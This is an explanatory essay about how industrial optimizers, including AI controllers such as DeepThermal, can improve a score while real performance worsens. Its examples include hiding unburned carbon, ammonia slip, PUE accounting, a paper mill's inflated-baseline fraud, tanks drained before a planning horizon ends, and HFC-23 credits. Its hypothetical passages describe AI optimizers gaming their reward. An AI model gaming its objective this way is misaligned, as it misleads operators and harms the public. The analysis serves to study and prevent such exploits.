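Unburned carbon in the ash accounts for a loss of 0.85% of the heat when the ash is 3% carbon, and 2.39% when it is 8%. Suppose the optimizer cuts the air, which lowers the flue-gas loss by 0.8 percentage points but raises the carbon in the ash from 3% to 8%. If the efficiency calculation still uses 3%, reported efficiency rises from 90.0% to 90.8%, while true efficiency falls to about 89.3%.

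The energy balance still closes because the missing energy leaves the plant in unburned carbon in the ash. The boiler burns about 0.8% more coal for the same steam, which accurate coal and steam meters would eventually reveal but a coal feeder with an error of 1% would not. A laboratory can also measure the carbon in the ash, but occasional samples may miss the hours when the boiler ran short of air.

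This example shows what is possible, but the best-known AI system of this kind did not behave that way in its published tests. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes software that learned to run coal boilers from one to two years of operating records. The team deployed it in four large power plants in China. The software's reward is 0.8 times the combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times the reduction in nitrogen oxides (NOx), with penalties for breaking limits such as load, pressure and temperature limits.

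In tests at the Nanning power station, operators followed the software's recommendations for 1 to 1.5 hours. Efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at three loads, while the carbon in the fly ash, the oxygen in the flue gas and the exhaust temperature all fell. An optimizer might also lower the oxygen and exhaust temperature by starving the boiler of air, so the fall in ash carbon is the important finding. It is good evidence that the gain was real, though only for short tests at one station.

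### Ammonia slip

Coal plants and cement kilns often remove NOx by injecting ammonia, which reacts with the NOx to form N2 and water. Some ammonia passes through unreacted. This ammonia slip can form fine particles in the air and sticky salts in the equipment. Injecting more ammonia usually lowers NOx but increases slip.

Suppose flue gas arrives with 300 parts per million (ppm) of NOx, and removing each molecule of NOx takes one molecule of ammonia. A plant injects 270 ppm of ammonia, of which 268 react and 2 slip through, leaving 32 ppm of NOx. An optimizer rewarded for low NOx raises the dose to 315 ppm. Now 285 react, leaving 15 ppm of NOx, but 30 ppm of ammonia go up the stack. The optimizer has cut the measured NOx by 17 ppm but added 28 ppm of unmeasured ammonia to the stack gas.

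With good meters on the ammonia supply and on NOx before and after the treatment, an engineer could estimate the ammonia slip by subtraction. If the ammonia and incoming NOx readings each have a standard deviation of 1%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 4 ppm, so the engineer would notice a slip of 30 ppm but could easily miss one of 5 ppm. A balance on all the nitrogen would be useless, because the reaction makes too little N2 to detect against the N2 that came in with the air.

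The penalties that Zhan and colleagues name for DeepThermal do not include ammonia. However, the NOx readings they report come from upstream of the treatment reactor, where extra ammonia can't improve them. Those readings stayed roughly level during the tests, and nothing suggests that the software gained by causing ammonia slip. A reward based on NOx measured at the stack, with no penalty for ammonia, would be easier to exploit.

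*A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026) tested a newer cement-plant controller, focused on NOx, in 3,761 optimization trials that began from normal operation. The controller predicted an average NOx reduction of 34%, with clinker quality and production preserved. That prediction doesn't establish what a stack would emit. Neither study shows an AI lowering NOx in a way that increases ammonia, so this remains a possibility here.

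### Can software estimate the missing stream?

A soft sensor, which is software that estimates an unmeasured quantity from a plant's existing meters, could fill the gap. A plant could measure N2O for a year, train a soft sensor on the results, and include its estimate in the objective with a price. Unlike a fixed emission factor, the estimate would respond when the optimizer changed the air supply.

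Soft sensors for N2O can be accurate. In *Enhancing the interpretability of spatially variable N2O model predictions with soft sensors*, Raeisi Gahrouei, Ramin and colleagues (2026) trained five types of machine-learning model on records from the Kralingseveer plant in the Netherlands, where covers over the tanks let researchers collect the gas. Four of the five explained 79–89% of the variation in N2O from one tank. On data from a simulated plant with perfect sensors, the average was 97%.

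The team used the simulation to test the models in conditions that were not in their training data. Accuracy fell by 11% when poor mixing reduced the aerated volume by a fifth, by 13% when the N2O data were biased, and by 47% when the simulated ammonia oxidizers made N2O by a different mechanism. An optimizer could steer the plant into such conditions, just as it may search conditions for which a neural-network plant model had little training data.

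The location of the original measurements matters too. In the poor-mixing case, emissions from the whole simulated works differed by 53% from the normal case, but those from the first aerated tank differed by only 6%. A soft sensor trained on that tank could estimate its emissions accurately and still miss most of the increase across the works. An optimizer penalized only for the first tank's N2O would improve its score by moving the emissions downstream.

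Raeisi Gahrouei and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy differed in which measurements they ranked as most important. This is a minor problem for estimating a yearly total, but an optimizer needs a model that predicts how N2O will change when it turns down the air. A model can predict N2O well from the time of day and the temperature, which tend to correlate with it, and still get the effect of the blowers wrong.

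Even random errors can make emissions look lower than they are when an optimizer picks the setting with the lowest estimate. Suppose ten settings all actually emit 10 kilograms of N2O a day, and the soft sensor's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms. That is 15%, within the 10–25% uncertainty that Raeisi Gahrouei and colleagues give for N2O measurements themselves. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 7.7 kilograms, so the optimizer will report an average cut of about 23% even though emissions haven't changed.

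Errors can also hide a real loss. Suppose a new setting saves 500 kWh a day and the soft sensor estimates that N2O falls from 10 to 9 kilograms, when it actually rises to 12. The works appears to avoid 473 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent a day but adds 346. The nitrogen balance closes with either N2O figure because the software assigns the remaining nitrogen to N2.

Designers can make an optimizer more cautious about such errors. Zhan and colleagues trained DeepThermal partly on a simulator learned from plant records, knowing that the simulator would be wrong in places. Their method discards a prediction if small random changes to the inputs alter the output too much. Where the records contain few similar situations, it divides the predicted reward by a number that grows as the data get sparser. The same precautions would suit an N2O soft sensor, and they would discourage the optimizer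 from favoring conditions where the sensor's estimates are low but the data are sparse.

They would help less if the bacteria changed. The community in a tank can shift over months while oxygen, flow and temperature stay within their usual ranges. The records would then contain plenty of similar situations, and the method would rely on an estimate that was no longer accurate. The works would have to measure its N2O again to detect the error.

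## Losses moved across an accounting boundary in space or time

Accurate meters do not help when a loss moves to where the score does not count it as a loss. In data centers, for example, the most common efficiency score separates the computing equipment from the rest of the building, and a loss can move from one side to the other even when the electricity on both sides is accurately metered.

### PUE and the fans inside the servers

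The score is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total facility energy / IT energy

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by its IT (information technology) energy, which is the energy used by servers and other computing equipment. The total also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. A building with no overhead would have a PUE of 1, so lower is better. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reports that the industry average fell from around 2.5 in 2007 to around 1.5, and that customers now put PUE requirements in their tenders. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to lower it.

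PUE counts all the power a server draws as useful, including the power for its internal fans. Malcolm Howe of the engineering firm Cundall told DatacenterDynamics that fans can use up to 10% of the power supplied to the IT equipment in an air-cooled rack.

Warmer air in the server room reduces the energy needed for cooling, but the server fans then have to spin faster. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, according to *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021), so a fan that spins 20% faster draws 73% more power. Warm chips also leak more current, which uses electricity without any extra computing. PUE counts both increases as IT energy. Warmer air therefore improves the score both by lowering the cooling energy and by raising the energy that counts as useful.

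ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* gives an example in which an operator raises the inlet air temperature of a densely packed data center from 79°F to 84°F (about 26°C to 29°C). Cooling energy falls by 10%, but IT energy rises by 20%. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) improves even though total energy use rises by 8%, or 80,000 kilowatt-hours.

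ENERGY STAR does not give the underlying totals, but they follow from its figures if cooling is the only overhead. The table is a reconstruction on that assumption:

| | At 79°F | At 84°F |
|---|---|---|
| IT energy (MWh) | 600 | 720 |
| Cooling energy (MWh) | 400 | 360 |
| Total (MWh) | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| PUE | 1.67 | 1.50 |

If the building also used 100 MWh for lighting and power losses, PUE would fall from 1.76 to 1.59, but total electricity use would still rise by 80 MWh. The energy balance closes at both temperatures because nearly all the electricity entering the building leaves as heat.

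A short formula gives the break-even point. Suppose cooling is the only overhead, and warmer air cuts cooling energy by a share s and raises IT energy by a share g. PUE always improves, but total energy rises whenever

g > s × (PUE − 1),

where PUE is the value before the change. At a PUE of 1.67, a 10% cut in cooling energy is a real saving only if IT energy rises by less than 6.7%. At a PUE of 1.1, which some of the best sites reach, the limit is 1%. The more efficient the building already is, the easier it is to lower PUE while wasting energy.

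ENERGY STAR's example doesn't name an actual data center, and its 20% rise in server power over 3°C looks steep. *Is Hot IT a False Economy?* (Clement, Burdett and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from ASHRAE, the engineering society whose temperature guidelines most data centers follow. One common class of server could use up to 20% more power at 35°C, the top of its allowed range, than at 20°C. For a newer class built for warmer air, the increase is generally about half as large. A typical data center would probably lose less than the one in the example, but at a low PUE even a small rise in server power is enough to cancel the saving.

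Energy use can also move across the accounting boundary without any change in temperature. In some data centers, the cooling units' fans help push air through the servers, so the servers' own fans do less work. An optimizer that slowed the cooling units' fans would reduce the energy PUE counts as overhead, but the server fans would use more energy, which PUE counts as useful. Clement and colleagues tested servers from 2012 to 2017 in a wind tunnel, at 20°C to 30°C and two air pressures. Even minor changes affected the servers' efficiency, and simulations of whole data centers showed that warmer operation can make a data center less efficient overall.

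### Liquid cooling has the same trade-off

Liquid cooling can eliminate server fans, but warm chips still leak current. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated liquid-cooled data centers in the climates of 57 cities. They took the effect of temperature on server power from measurements of a server training a machine-learning model. The server's power rose about 0.28% for each degree Celsius that the incoming water warmed.

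Cooling water that is 10°C warmer raises server power by 2.8%, which is enough to matter when cooling is already efficient. If cooling uses 5% as much energy as the servers, the warmer water has to cut cooling energy by more than half to offset the increase in server power.

Zhang and colleagues found that the water temperature with the lowest PUE need not be the one with the lowest total energy use. With evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest at 31°C in Hong Kong and at 21°C in San Francisco, although warmer water still reduced the cooling system's contribution to PUE. San Francisco's mild air can do most of the cooling without chillers even when the water is fairly cool, so warmer water saves little there. In both cities, an optimizer rewarded for low PUE would make the water warmer than the temperature that minimizes total energy use.

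The exact temperatures depend on a power curve from one server at three water temperatures. Zhang and colleagues also note that the power draw of future chips might stay steady in warmer water, which would make the two optima coincide.

### When warmer operation does save energy

In hot climates, Zhang and colleagues found that warmer water reduced total energy use, up to a point, because it avoided many hours of chiller operation. ENERGY STAR advises operators to run as warm as their equipment and the ASHRAE guidelines allow, up to about 80°F, and says each degree can save up to 4% of cooling costs.

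*The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), a study of computing for the ATLAS particle-physics experiment, reports that raising the cooling setpoint by 10% can save 15% of energy without reducing computing throughput. The throughput check matters because modern processors slow down when they get too hot. This may reduce the power they draw, but the work takes longer, and PUE does not measure the delay.

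*Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) combines a variable inlet temperature with software that packs computing work onto fewer servers. This lowered PUE to 1.16, compared with 1.37 at a fixed 18°C and 1.23 at a fixed 24°C. The lower PUE reflected a real saving, because both IT and cooling energy fell.

According to the same study, PUE can also penalize a real saving. Suppose the data center in the ENERGY STAR example could run without server fans, cutting IT energy from 600 to 540 MWh while cooling stayed at 400 MWh. Total use would fall by 60 MWh, but PUE would rise from 1.67 to 1.74, so an optimizer that minimized PUE would reject the change.

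### What TUE repairs

Total-power usage effectiveness (TUE) moves the line inside the server. It uses a second ratio, ITUE, which is the energy entering the IT equipment divided by the energy that reaches its electronic components. The difference goes to fans, power supplies and voltage regulators. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the IT energy:

TUE = ITUE × PUE = total facility energy / energy reaching the components

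To apply this to the reconstructed example, suppose the fans originally took 60 of the 600 MWh and the components took the rest. The result depends on where the extra 120 MWh went:

| | At 79°F | At 84°F, extra energy goes to fans | At 84°F, extra energy leaks in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (MWh) | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Components (MWh) | 540 | 540 | 660 |
| PUE | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| TUE | 1.85 | 2.00 | 1.64 |

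If the fans used the extra energy, TUE rises by 8%, the same as the total. But if the chips lost it as leakage current, TUE improves even though the building wastes more, because that current still reached the components. TUE would therefore be of little use for the liquid-cooled servers that Zhang and colleagues studied, where leakage drives the increase. A score based on energy per completed computation would reveal both problems, but operators would first need to agree on a standard unit of computing work.

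Some operators install backup power units in the racks instead of elsewhere in the building, so that the units' losses count as IT energy. Howe told DatacenterDynamics, "You're just moving it from one side of the line to the other." TUE also removes the benefit of this reclassification.

The industry has been slow to adopt TUE, partly because companies that rent out data center space often know little about their customers' servers. Gérard Thibault of the operator Kao Data argues in the same article that PUE remains the best option until more detailed data are available, and says that customers use it to judge whether they are paying a fair price for energy. In the ENERGY STAR example, a customer who pays for the building's electricity would get a bigger bill even though PUE had improved.

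An AI system that controls only the chillers could cause the same problem if its reward stops at the chillers' electricity meter.

### Two paper mills and a five-day baseline

An accounting boundary can also be a date. Some electricity programs pay large customers to use less power when demand is high, and measure the reduction against a baseline from an earlier period. A customer who uses more power during the baseline period will later appear to have cut back.

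Two paper mills in Maine did this in 2007, with people making the decisions at both. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, investigated both mills. The facts about the Rumford mill come from FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), in which the mill's owner, Rumford Paper Company, accepted them.

ISO New England, the regional grid operator, ran the program. It set each customer's first baseline by averaging the power that the customer drew from the grid on five business days, between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. Customers could then offer each day to reduce their demand on the next one. If ISO New England accepted an offer, it paid the customer

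payment = price × (baseline − power drawn from the grid).

The baseline normally adjusted to recent consumption, but the calculation excluded every day that ISO New England accepted an offer from the customer. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

The Rumford mill used about 95 megawatts and normally generated nearly all of it on site. An energy consultant, Richard Silkman, proposed that the mill turn its generator down while ISO New England measured its baseline. On the five baseline days in July 2007, the mill's draw from the grid jumped to 30–45 megawatts shortly before 7 a.m. and dropped to 5–10 just after 6 p.m. The mill then ran its generator as usual and offered a reduction almost every working day until early February 2008. It nearly always bid the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour, which was below the market price,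 so ISO New England nearly always accepted.

The Lincoln mill followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against its owner, Lincoln Paper and Tissue. The sums were:

| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in on-site generation during baseline days | 30–40 MW | 3 MW |
| Cost of replacement power | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Total paid by ISO New England | $3,336,965 | $445,901 |
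| Mill's share | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |

Intermediaries received the rest, and electricity consumers across New England bore the cost. FERC concluded that the reductions they paid for never occurred.

Rumford accepted that it had never reduced its consumption in response to the program, but it neither admitted nor denied fraud. Its managers had repeatedly questioned whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and his firm had assured them that it was. The company agreed to return its share and pay a $10 million penalty. Because Rumford was in bankruptcy, FERC accepted about $3.04 million in full settlement.

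Lincoln argued in its defense that nobody had told it how to set a baseline, that the program's rules did not forbid what it had done, and that its old generator was too unreliable to count as part of normal operation. It also described the generator's usual output as "pre-existing" demand response that deserved payment. FERC replied that turning the generator down in exactly those hours had cost money and served no legitimate purpose, and that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific program rule. It imposed a $5 million penalty and ordered Lincoln to return its share.

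The dispute then went to federal court, but Lincoln went bankrupt and settled before trial. In FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln accepted the facts and the full sums, again without admitting or denying fraud. FERC did not know how much of the money it would collect.

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) fined Silkman $1.25 million, and a parallel FERC order found that his firm, Competitive Energy Services, had also manipulated the market. Silkman, his firm and Lincoln all denied wrongdoing, according to press reports cited in Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England*. After the Rumford settlement, the journalist Tux Turkel quoted the firm as saying that FERC's case would not survive a fair hearing in court. Silkman and the firm eventually settled for $1,475,000, to be paid over seven years,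 according to the Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020).

### Could an optimizer find the same plan?

At both mills, on-site generation plus grid power equalled consumption in every hour. Nobody tampered with a meter, so a second meter on the grid connection would have given the same readings. FERC's case was about the mills communicating that the baseline was normal and that they were willing and able to reduce their demand. If FERC was right, the mills broke a general rule against market manipulation as well as profiting from a badly designed formula. But no numerical limit in the plant would have stopped an optimizer from doing the same.

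Most of what consumers lost went to the mills and the intermediaries, and those payments cancel out if everyone's gains and losses count equally. The remaining losses are the wasted replacement power, about $120,000 at Rumford, and the harm from leaving the grid operator to rely on reductions it could not call on.

Software that minimized a mill's electricity bill, net of these payments, could lower that net bill by inflating the baseline. It would need to plan at least two weeks ahead, because the scheme loses money during the baseline days and Rumford expected to take up to another week to earn it back. A longer planning horizon therefore makes this exploit more likely.

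To fix the problem, ISO New England linked the minimum offer to fuel prices in February 2008, and the minimum rose from $50 to $121 within days. Offers at that price would succeed less often, so baselines would adjust to actual consumption more often. Lincoln's baseline had already drifted from 19.39 to 17.73 megawatts after a few of its offers failed, mostly because it missed the deadline. If the mill's normal draw was still 16 megawatts, that drift removed about half of the inflation in its baseline.

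### Running down a tank before the plan ends

The end of a process optimizer's planning horizon is an accounting boundary in time. If the score gives no value to what is left in the plant at that point, the highest-scoring plan uses up whatever it can.

Suppose a plant makes liquid oxygen and delivers 20 tonnes a day. Its tank holds 60 tonnes and is full on Monday morning. The plant can make up to 40 tonnes a day. Because the price of electricity varies, a tonne costs €50 to make from Monday to Wednesday, €90 from Thursday to Saturday, and €50 again on Sunday.

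The optimizer plans three days at a time and minimizes production cost. The tank holds exactly enough for three days of deliveries, so from Monday to Wednesday the optimizer makes nothing. It reports a cost of zero, whereas keeping the tank full would have cost €3,000, or €50 a tonne. The mass balance closes, because 60 tonnes left the tank and 60 tonnes reached customers. But from Thursday the plant has to make every tonne at €90.

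| Method | Made Mon–Wed (t) | Made Thu–Sat (t) | Six-day cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate three-day plans | 0 | 60 | 5,400 |
| A new three-day plan every morning | 40 | 20 | 3,800 |
| One six-day plan | 60 | 0 | 3,000 |

All three methods make the same deliveries and leave the tank empty on Saturday night, so their costs are comparable. The €3,000 saving that the optimizer reported on Wednesday was really a loss of €2,400.

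Replanning every morning, as model predictive control (MPC) would, recovers two thirds of that loss. Tuesday's plan is the first to include the expensive Thursday, and Wednesday's is the first to include Friday, but Saturday enters the plan only after the cheap days are over.

### Terminal constraints

In economic model predictive control (MPC), which maximizes profit, one standard remedy is a terminal constraint. It requires every plan to end in a specified state, often the most profitable steady state, so the controller can no longer plan to finish with an empty tank.

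With constant prices, an accurate model and no disturbances, this constraint comes with a guarantee. Let x be the state of the plant, u the controller's move and ℓ(x, u) the profit in one step. Let ℓ* be the profit per step at the best steady state, and V(x) the highest total profit of any plan that starts at x and ends at that steady state. After the first move, the plant is in a new state, x⁺. From there the controller could follow the rest of its old plan and then stay at the steady state for one more step, so

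V(x⁺) ≥ V(x) − ℓ(x, u) + ℓ*.

Rearranging gives ℓ(x, u) ≥ ℓ* + V(x) − V(x⁺). When these inequalities are added up over T steps, all the V terms cancel except the first and the last:

average profit ≥ ℓ* + [V(x₀) − V(x_T)] / T

If V is bounded, the last term goes to zero as T grows, so the controller's long-run average profit is at least that of the best steady operation. However, this guarantee applies to ℓ, the profit in the score, so it does not cover any harm the score leaves out.

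A constraint can also be too strict. Suppose the oxygen plant must end every three-day plan with a full tank. It makes 60 tonnes at €50 a tonne and another 60 at €90, for a total of €8,400. The 60 tonnes left on Saturday night would cost €3,000 to replace on Sunday, so the net cost is €5,400. That is no better than draining the tank, because the plant cannot use its stored oxygen to avoid expensive electricity if the tank must end up full.

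### Terminal prices

The alternative is a terminal price, which credits the plan for any oxygen left in the tank at the end. With a terminal price of €70 a tonne, the plant fills its tank when production costs €50 a tonne and empties it when production costs €90. The total cost over the six days is €3,000, the same as with the six-day plan, even though each plan still covers only three days.

Any price between €50 and €90 gives this result. At €40, the optimizer drains the tank by Wednesday, as before. At €100, it pays €90 a tonne to keep the tank full through the expensive days.

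Ideally, the credit for the plant's final state would equal the most the plant could earn from that state after the horizon. Maximizing profit within the horizon plus this credit would then also maximize long-run profit. In practice the credit is an estimate. If it is never off by more than ε, it can overvalue the chosen plan by at most ε and undervalue the best plan by at most ε, so the chosen plan earns at most 2ε less than the best one over the long run.

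### What terminal conditions cannot cover

A terminal price or constraint can apply only to something the model tracks. Suppose a catalyst costs €600,000 and lasts 60 weeks, which works out to €10,000 a week. If the optimizer runs the reactor hotter, the plant earns an extra €4,000 a week, but the catalyst lasts only 40 weeks, which raises its cost to €15,000 a week. The plant loses €1,000 a week overall, but over a one-month horizon the optimizer's objective includes a €16,000 gain and no replacement cost.

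If the model tracks the catalyst's remaining life, the owner can charge for its use based on the €600,000 replacement cost. A hot week then costs €15,000 in catalyst instead of €10,000, and the optimizer does not raise the temperature. If the model treats the catalyst as permanently fresh, it has no variable for catalyst life that the owner could price.

The model may also track the wrong property of a stock. If a constraint covers only the level of the oxygen tank, the optimizer can fill the tank with less pure oxygen, which is cheaper to make. The plan would end with the required 60 tonnes in the tank, but the plant might not be able to sell the oxygen.

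The optimizer can also use up emergency reserves. Suppose the oxygen plant breaks down one day in every hundred, and a missed delivery costs €20,000. Keeping one day's supply in the tank is then worth about €200 a day. A plan that leaves out breakdowns gives this reserve no value, however long its horizon. The €70 terminal price does not protect the reserve either, because the optimizer still empties the tank by Saturday night.

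Sometimes nobody knows the right price for a later loss. Warmer air in a data center might shorten the servers' lives, but an optimizer that minimizes this month's electricity bill would ignore this. The evidence reviewed by Clement and colleagues is mixed. ASHRAE's data suggest that servers fail 1.2 times as often at 27°C as at 20°C, and 1.6 times as often at 35°C. Intel, however, ran data centers at about 33°C for eight years and found no increase in component failures. The right charge for wear could be substantial or close to zero, depending on which evidence the owner believes.

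## Trading a priced quantity against one with no price or the wrong price

A score can also put the wrong price, or no price, on something the plant measures. An optimizer can exploit this even if the weights are the score's only fault, with every stream metered accurately and every effect falling inside the plant boundary and within the year.

### Water against electricity

A data center can shed heat through a dry cooler, which blows outdoor air over coils of warm liquid, or through an evaporative tower, which also sprays water on the coils. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, and wet coils can cool the liquid below the temperature of the air, so the fans use less energy and the chillers run for fewer hours.

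If evaporation carried away all the heat, each kilowatt-hour would take about 1.5 litres of water. The cooling tower also has to drain some water to remove the salts that evaporation leaves behind. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, evaporative systems used between 0.38 and 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, with a median of 1.21. Dry systems use no water on site.

Water use was highest in hot, dry climates, where evaporation also kept its energy advantage over the widest range of coolant temperatures. A score that counts only electricity therefore favours evaporation most where water is likely to be scarce. The amounts can matter locally. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, 29% of the city's consumption, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite.

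Often there is no trade-off between water and power. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in 75.6% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, with a median of 1.075 against 1.083 for evaporative cooling. The main reason is the spray pump, which the model runs continuously above freezing. It draws 0.25 kilowatts for every 10 kilowatts of computing, even on days when the fans alone would be enough. Switching it off on those days would save both water and power, and evaporative cooling would then probably have the lower PUE more often.

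Where evaporation does save electricity, the choice depends on the price of water. Suppose dry cooling needs Δ kilowatt-hours more than evaporation for each kilowatt-hour of computing, evaporation uses W litres, and electricity costs e dollars per kilowatt-hour. The two systems cost the same to run when a cubic metre of water costs

q = 1,000 × e × Δ / W.

Suppose a hot, dry site has 10 megawatts of computing, with W = 2, Δ = 0.03 and e = $0.10. Every hour, dry cooling uses 300 kilowatt-hours more electricity than evaporation, and evaporation uses 20 cubic metres of water.

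| Price of water ($/m³) | Extra electricity for dry cooling ($/h) | Water for evaporation ($/h) | Cheaper system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | Evaporative, by $30 |
| 1.00 | 30 | 20 | Evaporative, by $10 |
| 1.50 | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| 3.00 | 30 | 60 | Dry, by $30 |

With the same electricity gap, the switch would come at about $2.50 a cubic metre if water use were the median 1.21 litres, and at $7.90 if it were 0.38 litres. Zhang and colleagues leave out the water that a power station may use to generate dry cooling's extra electricity. At 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, that would be 0.6 cubic metres an hour, too little to change this comparison.

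An optimizer at an existing site can choose when to spray water for cooling, though it can't replace the cooling system. On a mild day, each hour of spraying might save 20 kilowatt-hours and use 8 cubic metres of water. With electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that saves $0.25 per cubic metre. On a hot day, an hour of spraying might keep a chiller off, saving 900 kilowatt-hours and using 15 cubic metres, or $6 per cubic metre. If the objective puts no price on water, the optimizer sprays on both days, but at $2 per cubic metre it sprays only on the hot day.

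When Zhang and colleagues raised the outdoor temperature at which spraying starts from 1°C to 20°C, median water use fell by 70%. They recommend that data centers report water use per kilowatt-hour alongside PUE.

### Quality that no test covers

Suppose five settings affect a product and the laboratory tests three properties. For small adjustments, there are then at least two independent ways to change the settings together without changing any of the three results. The optimizer can keep adjusting the settings in these ways as long as its objective improves, and this may change untested properties such as shelf life, trace impurities or resistance to wear.

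In an invented example, a plastic pipe maker adds 2 kilograms of stabilizer to each tonne of resin to slow the pipe's ageing. The plant tests density, melt flow and strength on the day of production. The optimizer halves the stabilizer, which saves €5 a tonne, and all three results stay within specification. The mass balance closes because a kilogram of resin has replaced a kilogram of stabilizer. But if pipe that costs €3,000 a tonne to buy and lay lasts 30 years instead of 50, each year of service costs €100 a tonne instead of €60.

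People caused a similar problem with the blood-pressure drug valsartan. In 2012, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai changed its process to raise the yield and lower costs, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The new chemistry also formed traces of NDMA, a probable carcinogen that the routine purity tests did not cover, and recalls did not begin until 2018.

Some 320-milligram tablets contained about 16 micrograms of NDMA, more than 150 times the daily intake the FDA considered acceptable. That is 0.005% of the drug by mass, far too little for a mass balance to detect. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer.

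Laboratories can test for NDMA now that they know about it. Ageing is harder to test for, because a realistic test can take months and an optimizer may change its settings every hour. Instead of testing every setting, the pipe maker could keep the stabilizer dose within the range for which it has long-term results.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The best-documented case of a wrong price comes from refrigerant plants run by people. The plants make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for polymers such as Teflon. The reaction also produces some HFC-23, a waste gas that plants in developing countries used to vent. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

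Under the treaty's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a plant that burned its HFC-23 earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it kept out of the air. Industrialized countries could use the credits towards their own targets, so each credit allowed its buyer to emit another tonne. Leaving out some small deductions, a plant's yearly credits were

credits = 11,700 × min(w, w_cap) × min(Q, Q_cap).

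Q is the output of HCFC-22 in tonnes, and w is the waste ratio, the tonnes of HFC-23 formed per tonne of HCFC-22. UNFCCC's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written by the UN panel that reviewed the method, explains the two caps. Q_cap was the plant's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004. The cap on w was the plant's lowest annual waste ratio in the same period or 3%, whichever was lower.

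The table shows what a tonne of HCFC-22 earned at different credited waste ratios, with credits at €8 each:

| Credited waste ratio | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Income (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 23 | 187 |
| 1.0% | 117 | 936 |
| 1.1% | 129 | 1,030 |
| 2.88% | 337 | 2,696 |
| 3.0% | 351 | 2,808 |

In 2010, HCFC-22 sold for a record €1,626 or so a tonne in China, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, a paper by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency. *Ethically Bankrupt* puts the cost of destroying HFC-23 at €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

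Each extra kilogram of HFC-23 earned about €94 and cost €2 to burn until the plant reached the cap, beyond which it earned nothing and wasted raw material. The most profitable waste ratio was therefore the cap, and a process optimizer maximizing profit under this formula would have tended to settle there.

The scheme's mistake was to apply the value of 11,700 to the gas that a plant destroyed, when the harm comes from the gas that a plant emits. Making a kilogram of HFC-23 and then burning it does nothing for the climate, but it earned 11.7 credits, which allowed someone else to emit 11.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

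A mass balance on the gas could not reveal this, because it would close just as well if the plant had generated half as much. UNFCCC's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* requires a monthly balance of the HFC-23 that a plant generates, stores, sells, burns and vents. In its worked example, a plant generates 200 tonnes, burns 150 and stores 30. All 50 unburned tonnes count as emissions until the plant burns the stored gas. This rule stops the plant from claiming credit for gas it might release later.

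### What the plants did

Schneider, Graichen and Stricker calculated the effect of credits at a waste ratio of 4%, then the upper limit, in their October 2004 *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*. At $3 a credit, the income would cut the cost of making HCFC-22 by 61%, and at $5 it would exceed the whole cost. From about $4, it would pay to build a plant just to burn its waste. The later rules lowered the limit to 3% and excluded new plants.

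In 2010, the campaign group CDM Watch, now Carbon Market Watch, asked the UN to revise the method. Its *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* analyses 163 monitoring reports from the registered plants. Before the scheme, waste ratios had ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% and often varied from year to year. Once the plants could earn credits, at least eleven ran at or just above their caps.

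The most informative periods came when a plant had used up its production cap and could earn nothing from HFC-23. Only two plants had a whole monitoring period like this, and both made much less HFC-23 during it. At one of them, Changshu Haike in China, HFC-23 averaged 1.1% of HCFC-22 output over five months, while HCFC-22 production stayed normal.

*Ethically Bankrupt* claims that this plant received about twice as many credits as it would have earned at a ratio of 1.1%. That looks too high, because the plant could not earn credits above its lowest ratio before the scheme, which was 1.64%, so its excess was at most about 50%.

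Output also varied with the crediting rules. The UN panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) also used data from the registered projects and reached the same conclusions. Plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they produced. He concluded that some of the claimed reductions may not have been real.

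This evidence comes from only two plants, and the UN panel noted that the waste ratio also depends on a plant's load and the age of its catalyst. Load probably doesn't explain the ratio at Changshu Haike, where output was normal.

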